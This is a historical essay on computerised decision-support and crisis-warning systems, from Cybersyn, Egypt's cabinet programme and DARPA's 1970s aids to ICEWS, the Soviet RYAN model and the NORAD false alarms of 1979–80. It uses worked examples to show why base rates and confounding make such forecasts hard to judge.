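The charge that Cybersyn was for show fits the operations room better than the network. Beer wanted President Allende to open the room in public and the minister to give a series of television broadcasts. He drafted Allende's speech and a long recorded explanation for visitors, and the team then argued over whether it was addressing ministers, officials, workers or the general public. Beer had always said the room should be "a control machine comprising men and artifacts", not a collection of interesting equipment. The principle was sound, but the room could not yet meet it because it had no working connections. The team had also probably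 not settled which decisions the room was for, since it had not agreed on an audience.

Flores, who became economics minister after the strike, gradually lost faith in the project. He still found it useful, but it could do nothing about the problems he faced as minister, which were runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit and falling copper prices.

### Egypt starts from the minister's question

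Egypt's Information and Decision Support Center served the cabinet. *Issue-Based Decision Support Systems for the Egyptian Cabinet* (El-Sherif and El Sawy, 1988) describes its systems as "issue-based", meaning that the team starts with a question ministers already have to settle, then works out which data and calculations would help. *Managing Institutionalization of Strategic Decision Support for the Egyptian Cabinet* (El Sherif, 1990) draws on 28 large projects, whose subjects included debt, customs reform, energy prices and the performance of public-sector companies.

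The method reduces the data a team needs. Suppose a finance minister owes foreign lenders $600 million next year but expects to have only $450 million, and must decide which payments to ask the lenders to postpone. The team needs the lender, amount, interest rate and due dates of every loan, and can ignore most of the other data the ministry collects. It can then show the minister the effect of each request. Postponing $150 million for a year at 8 per cent interest closes the gap but adds $162 million to the following year's payments. If those were already $500 million, they become $662 million, and the minister can see that the delay helps only if the country will have more foreign currency by then.

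The accounts of the Egyptian programme come from people close to it. El Sherif belonged to both the cabinet centre and the American University in Cairo, and the 1988 article was a competition paper, which gave its authors a reason to dwell on success. In *DSS for Strategic Decision Making* (1997), Kamel, who taught at the same university, also wrote of the programme's successes in what he called "messy, turbulent and changing environments". The 28 projects are good evidence that the cabinet kept asking for such systems. It is harder to tell whether the debt system got Egypt better terms. That would require a comparison of the loan agreements from before and after the system was introduced, and preferably an account from a negotiator who did not work for the centre.

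El Sherif was particularly concerned with institutionalisation, which means making a system part of an organisation's ordinary work so that it outlasts its first supporters. The system at the Mademsa factory was not institutionalised.

The worry about central power applies to Egypt too. A cabinet office that holds figures on every ministry's debts and every public company's results has an advantage over the people who supply them. The programme also set up systems in ministries and in the governorates, Egypt's provinces, which could give local officials some way to check the centre's figures. A system that begins with a pending decision is less likely to be only for display, because it has a user from the start. It can still be for show if the minister has already decided and wants numbers to justify the choice.

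### Exceptions or questions

Filtering by exception suits a large flow of similar measurements with a known normal range. Unlike a system that waits for a minister's question, it can reveal a problem that no one had thought to ask about. But it misses anything outside its chosen indicators, so a screen with no alerts may reassure officials who should be worried. For example, Chile's factories could all have been within their normal ranges on the morning the truckers' strike began.

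Starting from the minister's question avoids collecting data that nobody will use. This answers Ackoff's complaint about designers who never studied how an organisation made its decisions. But ministers ask about the problems they already see, and their questions reflect how they already understand them. A finance minister who asks only which loans to postpone may never learn that a different tax would have made the delay unnecessary. Building a system around a question also takes time, so the approach can work for customs reform, which can wait some months, but not for a government that is running out of fuel.

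In October 1972 the Chileans in effect used the Egyptian method, but much faster. They knew they had to find out each hour which roads were open, which trucks were free and who was running short. They could ask at once because engineers had already installed telex machines, originally to carry factory statistics.

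## DARPA's crisis warning and option aids

In 1974 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a crisis management programme that covered both the Chilean and the Egyptian approach. One of its two main products, the Early Warning and Monitoring System, monitored a steady flow of data for signs of trouble. The other, an "executive aid", helped officials look for a response to a problem they already had. *Final Report of the Cross-National Crisis Indicators Project* (Hopple, 1978) lists 18 current or past participants in the programme, including RAND, the Brookings Institution and Yale. They began with basic research, and by 1976 DARPA wanted software that command centres could use.

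### A broad definition of a crisis

CACI's *Executive Aid for Crisis Management* (1978), a report by the contractor that built the aid, defines a crisis as a period of increased military management activity at the national level, following an unexpected event that harms or threatens American interests. This definition replaces the usual test of threat, surprise and short time with one based on the work a crisis makes for the Pentagon. The event can happen inside the United States. Havron and Blanton, who worked for the same programme, defined a crisis more narrowly in *Simulation for Crisis Management* (1977), as a fast-moving situation abroad that is important enough for Washington to consider committing forces.

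Most social scientists had counted fewer than 20 crises involving the Defense Department since 1946. Using its own definition, CACI counted 307 by the end of 1976, or about ten a year. This gave users many more precedents, though a more mixed collection of them. The definition also excluded foreign disputes that faded before anyone at the Pentagon reacted, so the aid, like CASCON, could not show how often a dispute turns into a crisis.

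The aid held three files:

| File | Years | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 307 crises | 1946–76 | General features, such as location, length, warning time and outcome |
| 101 international crises | 1956–76 | Which of 57 American actions and 48 objectives were present |
| 41 crises | 1946–76 | Which of 18 kinds of management problem arose |

Three analysts, all with doctorates and some military background, did the coding from unclassified sources. Each analyst studied different crises and marked every item as present or absent, without grading its influence as CASCON did. The three then met to justify their codings to one another. CACI preferred this to having two people code the same crisis separately, which would have taken too long. The meetings probably caught careless mistakes, but they could not show how often independent coders would have disagreed.

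### From an objective to a list of actions

Suppose a hostile neighbour threatens a friendly government, and an action officer has to recommend a response. The officer turns on a Tektronix 4051, a small computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and loads the program from a cassette. From the list of 48 objectives the officer picks "preserve regime from external threat", which the United States had pursued in 34 of the 101 crises. For each of the 57 actions, the computer then looks up a conditional probability:

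P(action, given objective) = crises with both the action and the objective ÷ crises with the objective

It prints every action that scores more than 0.50, meaning that American officials had taken that action in at least 18 of those 34 crises. The officer can add objectives and weight some more heavily, which changes the scores and may change the list.

The officer can also look up individual cases. One part of the program finds earlier crises with the same objectives or actions. Another lists what the United States did and wanted in a particular crisis, such as the one in 1975 when Cambodian forces seized the merchant ship *Mayaguez*. The file of 41 crises records problems inside the government, including slow consultation between agencies, missing intelligence and exhausted staff. An officer could use that file as a checklist without relying on any claim about which actions work.

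CACI had first tried regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each factor, but the data were too lopsided for it. The simple frequencies that replaced it could mislead when an objective was rare or an action was common. Restoring a regime was an objective in only one of the 101 crises, so every action the United States took in that crisis would score a perfect 1.00 for that objective. Diplomacy occurred in 74 of the 101, so it would score about 0.73 even for an unrelated objective.

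The cut-off also hid unusual options, so an aid meant to widen policymakers' choices tended to print the most familiar ones. Protecting legal and political rights was the most common objective, with 50 crises, so an action had to occur in at least 26 of them to be listed. Of the 33 actions whose totals the report discusses, only five occurred in that many crises for any purpose. The other 28 could never be listed, however well they suited the objective. Lodging a protest, for example, occurred in 23 of the 101 crises. If 20 of those protests had been about legal rights, protest would have been nearly twice as common in legal-rights crises as in the whole file, and the program would still have left it out. Comparing each action's score with its overall frequency would have fixed this.

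### Habit and success

The probabilities describe what the United States did while pursuing an objective. Early in the report, CACI presents them as showing which actions went with achieving an objective, but it concedes in a later chapter that they do not assess whether the actions were effective. The later account is right, because the coders recorded only whether the United States had an objective in a crisis.

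Adding success to the data would not have been enough either. The file of 307 crises recorded whether each outcome was good or bad for the United States, so an analyst could have looked for the actions that most often accompanied good outcomes. In this invented example, the United States sends ships in 20 crises and keeps them at home in another 20.

| | Mild crises ending well | Severe crises ending well | All crises ending well |
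|---|---|---|---|
| Ships sent | 12 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 13 of 20 |
| No ships sent | 4 of 5 | 3 of 15 | 7 of 20 |

With or without ships, 80 per cent of the mild crises and 20 per cent of the severe ones end well, so the ships make no difference. Overall, 65 per cent of the crises with ships end well, against 35 per cent of those without, only because officials send ships more often to the mild crises.

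An analyst can sometimes deal with this by comparing similar crises, but sorting 101 crises by severity, adversary and period would leave few in each group. The period matters because American responses changed sharply over the 20 years. CACI found that military aid was the dominant pattern of action before 1966, and that afterwards the United States more often moved its forces or raised their alert status. A score that covers the whole period therefore averages two different policies. The sample was also unrepresentative, because CACI had deliberately included extra recent crises, extra major-power crises, and extra crises that lasted under a week or over a month.

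Like CASCON, the aid was much more useful as a record of past cases than as a guide to what the government should do. CACI called it "a form of institutionalized memory". A new official could learn from it what the government usually does, and could search the individual cases for exceptions.

### Evaluation by demonstration

CACI judged that it could not test the aid in a live crisis, so it showed the program to action officers who had worked in crisis centres and briefed staff from the Joint Chiefs, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the CIA and other offices. It wanted to know whether the aid rated options as the officers did, whether its results seemed accurate and reproducible, and whether users thought it helped them make faster and better decisions.

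Agreement with the officers is an odd test for a program meant to suggest options they had not thought of. A program that always agreed with them would add nothing, and someone would still have to find out which was right whenever they differed. The company revised the program in response to comments but reported no scores. It said that the "ultimate assessment" would come from use in command centres, and described no crisis in which the aid influenced a decision.

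The aid could have been tested without waiting for a real crisis. Havron and Blanton had proposed rehearsing selected parts of the crisis system away from the working command centres, which had no spare staff and could not risk disruption. Two similar groups of officers could have faced the same imaginary crisis, one with the aid and one without. Outside judges could then have compared the options each group considered, which would have tested the most important claim, that the aid led to better options.

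### Turning newspapers into numbers

The Early Warning and Monitoring System ran on event data. *A Guide to Event Data* (2017) gives the example of an analyst who has to estimate the chance of an attack on an embassy next month. The analyst reads about earlier attacks, threats and rebel recruiting, and arranges them into a timeline. Event data record such a timeline in a form that a computer can count.

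The system took its records from the World Event Interaction Survey, whose coders read newspaper reports. Each record gave a date, an actor, a target, a short summary and one of 22 event types. Ten types were cooperative, such as promising or agreeing, and twelve were conflictual, from rejecting and accusing to seizing and using force. *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System* (Davies and Bell, 1978) describes a database that went back to 1966 and covered 183 actors, including some that were not governments.

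A user chose two countries or regions and a period. The system then calculated five indicators for each month: total activity, cooperation, conflict, tension and uncertainty. It could also show each as a z-score, which measures how unusual a reading is for that pair of actors:

z = (this month's reading − past average) ÷ past standard deviation

If two countries normally have 10 hostile exchanges a month, with a standard deviation of 4, a month with 22 has a z-score of 3 and deserves attention. For two rivals that average 100 exchanges a month, with a standard deviation of 20, the same increase of 12 gives a z-score of only 0.6.

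Researchers estimated the monthly crisis probabilities from how a conflict indicator had moved during past crises. In the simplest version of this method, they would find every past month with a similarly high reading and count how many belonged to a crisis. If there were 40 such months and nine belonged to a crisis, the next month with that reading would get a probability of 9/40, or about 0.23.

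Davies and Bell demonstrate the system on relations between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1968, the year Soviet and allied forces invaded Czechoslovakia. The system found 297 events. The crisis probability rose in the spring, fell in June and rose again in July, a month before the invasion. This pattern looks more impressive on a chart than it would have to an official at the time, who would have seen a false alarm in the spring and then a reassuring fall in June. The case was probably not an independent test either, because Hopple's account of how the project developed its indicators includes a chart of Soviet–Czechoslovak conflict.

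Event data could also record one event several times. *The Keyword Option in the Analytic Early Warning and Monitoring System* (Pulley and Hopple, 1979) prints the results of a search on Vietnamese refugees, in which a single joint appeal by South-East Asian foreign ministers appears five times, once for each country. This is sensible for finding out what Malaysia did, but anyone adding up the region's dealings with Vietnam would count one statement as five.

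### How many warnings would be right?

The guide's forecasts came without a success rate, so it is worth working out what even a good system could have achieved. Suppose a crisis occurs in 1 month out of 100. The system flags 90 per cent of the crisis months, and also, by mistake, 10 per cent of the quiet ones. Over 1,000 months the results are:

| | Crisis | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 99 | 108 |
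| No warning | 1 | 891 | 892 |

Only 9 of the 108 warnings, or about 8 per cent, are right. The system has caught nearly every crisis, but most of its warnings are false because quiet months far outnumber months with a crisis.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This system is right in 900 of the 1,000 months, or 90 per cent, but a system that never gave a warning would be right in 99 per cent. Catching all ten crises would hardly help, because only 9 per cent of the system's warnings would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent instead would make nearly half of them right.

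An 8 per cent chance is still eight times the base rate, which is enough to justify an analyst spending an afternoon on the case, but not waking a minister or moving a fleet. An office that followed 200 pairs of countries would get about 22 warnings a month, 20 of them false. Its staff might well stop reading them, which would waste the system, or over-rely on it by treating every unflagged pair as safe. The risk for an unflagged pair is low, about 1 in 900, but mostly because crises are rare.

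The real system's lowest probabilities were also quite high. In the printouts for Eastern Europe in 1968, and in Pulley and Hopple's for Rhodesia in 1979, no month has a probability below 10 per cent. Taken literally, a steady 10 per cent means a crisis about every ten months. That rate may be reasonable for Rhodesia, which was fighting a war, but it would be far too high for most pairs of countries.

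Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd (1980), who designed a different warning aid for the same DARPA office, wrote in *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)* that there was "no satisfactory means of projection" for international warning. They had spent about two months in warning centres watching analysts struggle with more information than they could interpret. They thought the worst failures came when an analyst did not carry the analysis through to a forecast, or made one but did not give adequate warning. They wanted the computer to record the analyst's earlier reasoning, so that the analyst could more easily see when a new report changed the assessment.

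### Why the watch analysts did not get a system they could use

DARPA intended the warning system for the National Military Intelligence Center, part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, where watch analysts decide which incoming reports need immediate attention. Wittmeyer (1980) reports in *The Design and Transfer of Advanced Command and Control (C2) Computer-Based Systems* that the interim version arrived without a user manual, used too many research and statistical terms, and did not fit the analysts' daily work. It was also hard to run on the centre's computer, which was already heavily loaded and used a different operating system.

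The system used three-letter country codes, and the first military analyst to try its regional feature asked why he had to relearn all the nations of the world when the military already had two-letter codes. DARPA's team also had assurances that the Pentagon would provide a separate computer and people to help, but neither came. The transfer stalled indefinitely, even though the team had shown that the software was ready. Wittmeyer blames a failure to get approval from those with the authority to give it.

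Both DARPA products were installed at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The installation went fairly well and the programs ran, but the documentation was too limited to answer the school's questions about how to use all the features. Questions about the statistics also caused difficulty. The products had minimal impact at first. Other projects in the programme had similar trouble. One contractor team wrote a set of decision aids for the Marines in the programming language APL, but the Marines could accept software only in COBOL.

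Wittmeyer had documented the design of the system's software and knew it well. By 1980 Wittmeyer was also running a project to fix these problems, which was a reason to describe them vividly, but the details are specific enough to believe. Some of the problems were easy to fix. Davies and Bell had completed a clear guide by November 1978, so the version without a manual was probably distributed either before then or without the guide.

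The system's poor fit with analysts' daily work was a harder problem, because even a perfect manual could not have fixed it. Pulley and Hopple note that current intelligence looks 24 to 48 hours ahead. The system gave a probability for the month, based on *New York Times* reports that took one or two days to enter the database. An analyst with access to cables and intercepts would usually have known the news already.

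The database was more useful for background research, where it helped with information overload. In Pulley and Hopple's example, eight months of Rhodesia's dealings with the rest of the world produced 172 events, and a search for "sanctions" cut these to three, including a forecast by Margaret Thatcher that the sanctions would not be renewed. But the search matched only the exact words in the coders' short summaries. A search for "apartheid" in South Africa's relations with the world in 1966 found nothing.

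Wittmeyer recommended studying users and their tasks before writing any software, much as Ackoff had in 1967. The report also warned that managers, including military commanders, dislike spending effort on a computer and soon hand a machine that annoys them to an operator. Presidents and ministers normally worked through such an operator, so the system's success depended on analysts who had little use for it.

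### ICEWS, the second attempt

After the work of the late 1970s, research on early warning was, in Schrodt and Gerner's words, "moribund for about a decade." When DARPA returned to the topic in 2007 with the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), the main technical change was in how news reports were coded. Schrodt (2012) describes new schemes of event types that researchers had designed for automated coding. A program could now read a sentence saying that one government had accused another of shelling a village, and record the actor, the action and the target. It could process far more news than a team of student coders, but it might count the same event many times if many newspapers reported it.

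ICEWS forecast international crises, domestic crises, rebellion, insurgency and ethnic violence. In *Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues describe models that made monthly forecasts up to six months ahead for about two dozen countries in the area of the US Pacific Command. Lockheed Martin, which led the work, says on its page *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* that regional commanders could use the system to anticipate instability, decide where to send resources, and measure whether those resources were helping. As with the invented ships, measuring this is difficult because if commanders send the most help to the worst places, the help may appear to make things worse.

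Ward and colleagues call their forecasts "highly accurate", with few missed crises and few false alarms, and found that the models did about as well on new months as on the past data. Testing on new months is a clear advance on the 1970s. But a model can be highly accurate over all months and still fail in the few that matter. Suppose a country has one insurgency in ten years, lasting 24 months. A rule that predicts each month will be the same as the last is wrong only twice in those 120 months, when the insurgency begins and when it ends. The rule is right 98 per cent of the time but gives no warning of the insurgency's start, the only event that needed one. A fair test would therefore score the beginnings of crises separately and compare the model with that simple rule.

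Public arguments about ICEWS have mostly concerned single cases. In 2011 the magazine *WIRED* criticised it for missing the Arab Spring. Predictive Heuristics' *Conflict early warning*, a page on a forecasting blog, replies that the project covered only Asia at the time. That is a good answer to the charge that the forecast failed, but a senior official might still ask why the government's crisis warning system covered only one region.

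In the best-known success, according to AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, intelligence analysts using ICEWS forecast a possible domestic political crisis in Paraguay three months before its congress removed the president in June 2012, which surprised most of the world. Judging that forecast would require knowing how many other countries stayed calm after similar warnings were issued for them that spring. In the base-rate example, a system whose warnings were wrong more than nine times in ten would still have produced nine successes. The article presents the forecast as a successful prediction but does not report that any official acted differently because of it.

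Another American project of the period, EMBERS, used a better procedure. From November 2012 it automatically emailed its forecasts of protests to the intelligence agency that paid for it, and an independent team compared them each month with newspaper reports, so nobody could pick out the successful forecasts afterwards.

### Machine forecasting in 2025–26

Today's forecasters have much more data than DARPA's contractors had, and they often predict amounts rather than a yes or no. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run VIEWS, the best-known public system, which forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month for up to three years ahead. Predicting deaths avoids arguments about what counts as a crisis and helps aid agencies plan for wars already under way. The first month of a new war is still hard to predict, because new wars are rare and the months before them often look like many others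 that did not lead to war.

Forecasters also rely less on any single kind of evidence than they used to. HCSS's *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, recommends slow-changing measures of a country's structure for long-range warnings and faster-changing data for short-range ones. It favours combining statistical and qualitative methods, partly because a model that predicts well may explain little. An official told that a country's risk of conflict has doubled will want to know why before deciding how to respond.

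Some researchers now forecast the government's own judgements. *Forecasting Scary Events*, a draft from a University of Pennsylvania research group, reports better predictions of both new conflicts and new State Department travel warnings. Forecasts of travel warnings are useful to embassies and companies, and they are easy to score against the department's announcements. But they predict what officials will say about a danger, so if officials are slow to notice a certain kind of threat, a model that closely fits their past warnings will be slow too.

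## The Soviet RYAN model and the American false alarms of 1979–80

In 1979, the year after DARPA's contractors finished the guide to their warning system, the KGB began running a computer model to warn Soviet leaders of an American nuclear attack. The model compared the overall strength of the two superpowers rather than looking for bombers or missiles, on the theory that the United States might strike first if it ever got far enough ahead. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) gives the fullest description of the model. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The government released the report in 2015 but blacked out many of its sources.

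RYAN stands for the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", and the board's version, VRYAN, adds the word for "surprise". Later accounts often confuse the model with a 1981 order of the same name, which sent Soviet spies around the world to look for signs of a coming attack.

### How the model kept score

According to the board, the model's database held 40,000 weighted elements covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union on the same scale.

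| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The released text also includes a statement, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling that low. The board found no sign that the model was tied to any military plan, or that the leaders had prepared for such a result.

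The report doesn't give the weights, but a small invented example shows how much they could matter. Suppose Soviet military power is 90 per cent of American military power, and the Soviet economy is 30 per cent of the American one. If w is the weight on military power, then:

score = w × 90 + (1 − w) × 30

With equal weights the score is 60, and the country counts as safe. If the analysts give the economy three-quarters of the weight, the score is 45, close to the danger line, although neither country has changed. The real model had 40,000 such choices. Because it measured everything against an American score of 100, the Soviet score could also fall while the Soviet Union grew stronger, if the United States grew faster.

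Even a perfectly accurate score would have measured only strength. The KGB's analysts assumed that Soviet weakness would lead to an American attack, and none of the data could test that assumption. No country had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear power, so there was no base rate. The closest thing to a test counted against the assumption, because from 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons and it did not attack the Soviet Union. But the precedent Soviet leaders had in mind was Germany's surprise invasion of 1941, which they had lived through.

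The KGB had told the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The Politburo reportedly received monthly reports based on the model. The board suspects that a single number from a computer appealed to these leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

### What the spies had to find

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman who would become Soviet leader in November 1982, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. He made detecting signs of an attack the agency's first priority and ordered a special institute to have instructions ready by November 1981. Its staff asked for more time but did not get it.

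Some of the resulting instructions were reasonable. The KGB wanted to know about the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war and NATO's procedures for consulting on nuclear weapons. Other instructions were strange, such as tracking the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings on Wall Street, and watching slaughterhouses and blood banks. A list in the Wilson Center Digital Archive includes extraordinary meetings of the US National Security Council, which a president might call in any crisis, including one that Moscow had started.

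From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. The rule was good in principle because it helped headquarters distinguish a lack of evidence from a failure to look, but the officers knew what headquarters wanted. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, later said that stations had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. None of the London officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN thought an attack was close. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong, and suspected that their own alarmist reports were partly to blame.

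The board traces several of these reports. In March 1984 the London station sent Moscow an urgent cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise it had read about in a British newspaper. A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to the BBC. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because it had been instructed to report on blood drives, and headquarters singled out that report for praise. The reports went into the database with little context and, as was usual for the KGB, without naming their specific sources. The instructions had arisen from the leaders' fear, and the resulting reports seemed to confirm it.

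By Bayes' theorem, such reports should have barely changed Moscow's estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose a station under this kind of pressure would send an alarming report in 99 of 100 fortnights before an attack, and in 95 of 100 peaceful ones. An alarming report should then multiply the odds of an attack by 99/95, or about 1.04. An analyst in Moscow who thought it came from a sceptical observer might multiply them by three. If two stations then sent in the same BBC story without naming it, the analyst might multiply the odds by three for each report, and so by nine in total.

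Some people inside the system saw the danger. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between the KGB and Markus Wolf's East German foreign intelligence service. Lev Shapkin, a KGB general, warned against being deceived by the large number of measures the West might take. He also pointed out that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always on high alert, so an attack might come without triggering many of the indicators. He wanted to keep only the signs an attacker could not avoid giving. Under its new instructions, the KGB also withheld the full list of indicators from field officers, partly for secrecy and partly to prevent boilerplate reports.

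The list was still long. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park. By 1986 the East Germans could cover 226 of them to some degree. If each of those had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in a month with no preparations for an attack, about 11 would still appear on average. Officials therefore needed to know how many indicators, and which ones, should cause concern. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in the East German files that anyone had ranked or weighted the indicators, or set a number that would predict an attack.

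### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence routinely watched it. This time NATO tested new release procedures and moved imaginary forces through each stage of alert. According to the board, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the larger series of exercises that autumn included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers under radio silence.

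The Soviet reaction was unusually strong. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces went on 30-minute readiness around the clock. On 8 or 9 November Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. The board concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that the United States may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". It also conceded that it was hard to judge how concerned the Soviets were, and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

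Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Able Archer was not a near miss. He used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, which are much more open than Moscow's. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

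Miles also points out that the claimed link between RYAN and the exercise rests on Gordievsky, who remembered the November telegram but could not produce it. No copy has been found in the archives. Miles and the board also disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script turned to nuclear weapons, which would be an odd time for frightened commanders to relax. The board says Soviet forces returned to normal on 11 November, the last day of the exercise, which would mean the alert lasted through the whole nuclear phase.

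The case against a near miss is strong for the top leadership, since nobody has produced evidence that the Politburo considered striking first. It is weaker on what Soviet commanders believed, because much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke years later and had little reason to admit to panic, and from allies whom Moscow did not tell everything. Soviet-side documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worries about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn, but a leader can worry about war without believing that a particular exercise is the start of one. The evidence fits a real but limited military alert in a frightened period better than it fits final preparations for war.

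### Did the score change anything?

The dispute over Able Archer leaves open how much the model itself mattered. The board thought Soviet leaders' reliance on the model was probably a major factor in how they saw the danger of a surprise attack, but wrote that its influence on the Politburo "is not clear". According to Miles, RYAN was a "fledgling research and development project" in 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made.

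These accounts may describe different machines. The board's model added up national power, while the East German files are mostly about a later plan to process warning signs by computer. The board's model could have been running before the later system was finished, which would explain why the board describes 40,000 weights and Fischer found none. But the evidence for a working model is thin, coming mainly from sources that nobody outside the government can examine, along with Gordievsky's remark about a similar model that he placed in the Ministry of Defence.

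The timing also suggests that the score did not strongly influence the leaders. If it had governed their fears, these should have peaked in 1984, when it stood at 45, only five points from the critical threshold. But by the middle of that year KGB officers noticed that the urgency was fading. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow, who replied with "a strong Russian expletive". The leaders seem to have grown calmer partly because the attack they had expected for more than two years had not come, and partly because of changes in the leadership and a growing wish for better relations.

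Andropov seems to have been less certain than his orders suggested. In July 1981, two months after announcing the collection effort, he told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He thought they wanted superiority so that they could win without fighting, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong."

RYAN's clearest effect was on the KGB, which took officers and agents away from other work to run it. Wolf's note records that the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN by August 1984 and had created a new division the month before. The organisation was growing as the fear behind it began to fade. RYAN was still producing monthly reports in April 1989 and, according to Miles, closed only in late 1991. The last head of the KGB said the work had been reduced to regular reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs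 in the next few days.

### Two American false alarms

The American warning system of the same period failed in the opposite way. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a realistic test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers called a threat assessment conference, a telephone conference of senior commanders. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

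The officers meanwhile checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. The alarm ended after about six minutes, before anyone told President Carter. News of it added to the distrust in Moscow, and within days Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter to complain that there should be no errors in such matters.

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon began to show missiles again. The numbers kept changing, and displays at different command posts did not agree. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and officers who checked the sensors again found nothing. The fault came back on 6 June, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD constantly sent test messages to show that the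 line was working. These messages had the same form as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip had been turning some of the zeros into twos.

One of the false alarms may have come within a minute of being reported to President Carter. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a later CIA director, repeats a story he heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. A military aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report more than 200 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the aide called a third time and said that the other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blames the exercise data, which would date the story to November 1979. But that alarm happened in mid-morning Washington time, so the story fits June 1980 better.

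Both faults lay in the computers and communication lines that carried the warnings, while the sensors had worked properly. More screens would not have protected against such faults, because one bad source could feed many screens at once. It helped that officers could bypass the computers and directly check data from the satellites and radars, which detect missiles by different physical means.

### Errors that sensors can catch and errors they cannot

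Radars can check within minutes whether 2,200 missiles are in flight, but a RYAN score of 45 predicts almost nothing that anyone could check. A peaceful month is equally consistent with the Americans being no threat and with their not being ready yet. No sensor measures a government's intentions, and the KGB had no spy who could report an American decision to attack. Rupp could report what NATO was doing during a particular exercise, so his reports could show that Able Archer was not an attack, but they could not rule out a later one.

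Being able to disprove a false alarm quickly helps only if there is time to do so. The board estimates that by 1983 new Soviet radars and satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles that reached West Germany that December cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The board notes that these missiles could not have reached Moscow from their planned sites. But if the Soviet figure had been right, a six-minute check like the American one of November 1979 would have left about two minutes for a decision.

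A high estimate of the risk of attack, built up over years, can also make a sudden false alarm more dangerous. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely when missiles are coming as when they are not. An officer who had put the odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000,000 should now put them at 1 to 1,000, and can treat the alarm as a fault while waiting for radar data. An officer who had put the odds at 1 to 1,000 after reading two years of alarming reports should now consider an attack as likely as not.

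The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its new satellite system reported a mass launch from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, immediately judged the report false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Miles argues that commanders who expected an attack would have challenged him. That is a fair point, but they may have distrusted a system that was only a year old. Miles agrees that Soviet officials had limited confidence in their own technology. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, later urged scepticism about any computerised warning system, citing American ones that had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks.

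American analysts also had to judge whether the Soviet fear was genuine. In May and August 1984 they told President Reagan that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war, and they dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board thought the analysts had far too little information about the Soviet leadership to be so sure. It recommended that analysts facing such questions set out each plausible explanation and judge both how likely it is and how serious the consequences would be if they wrongly rejected it.

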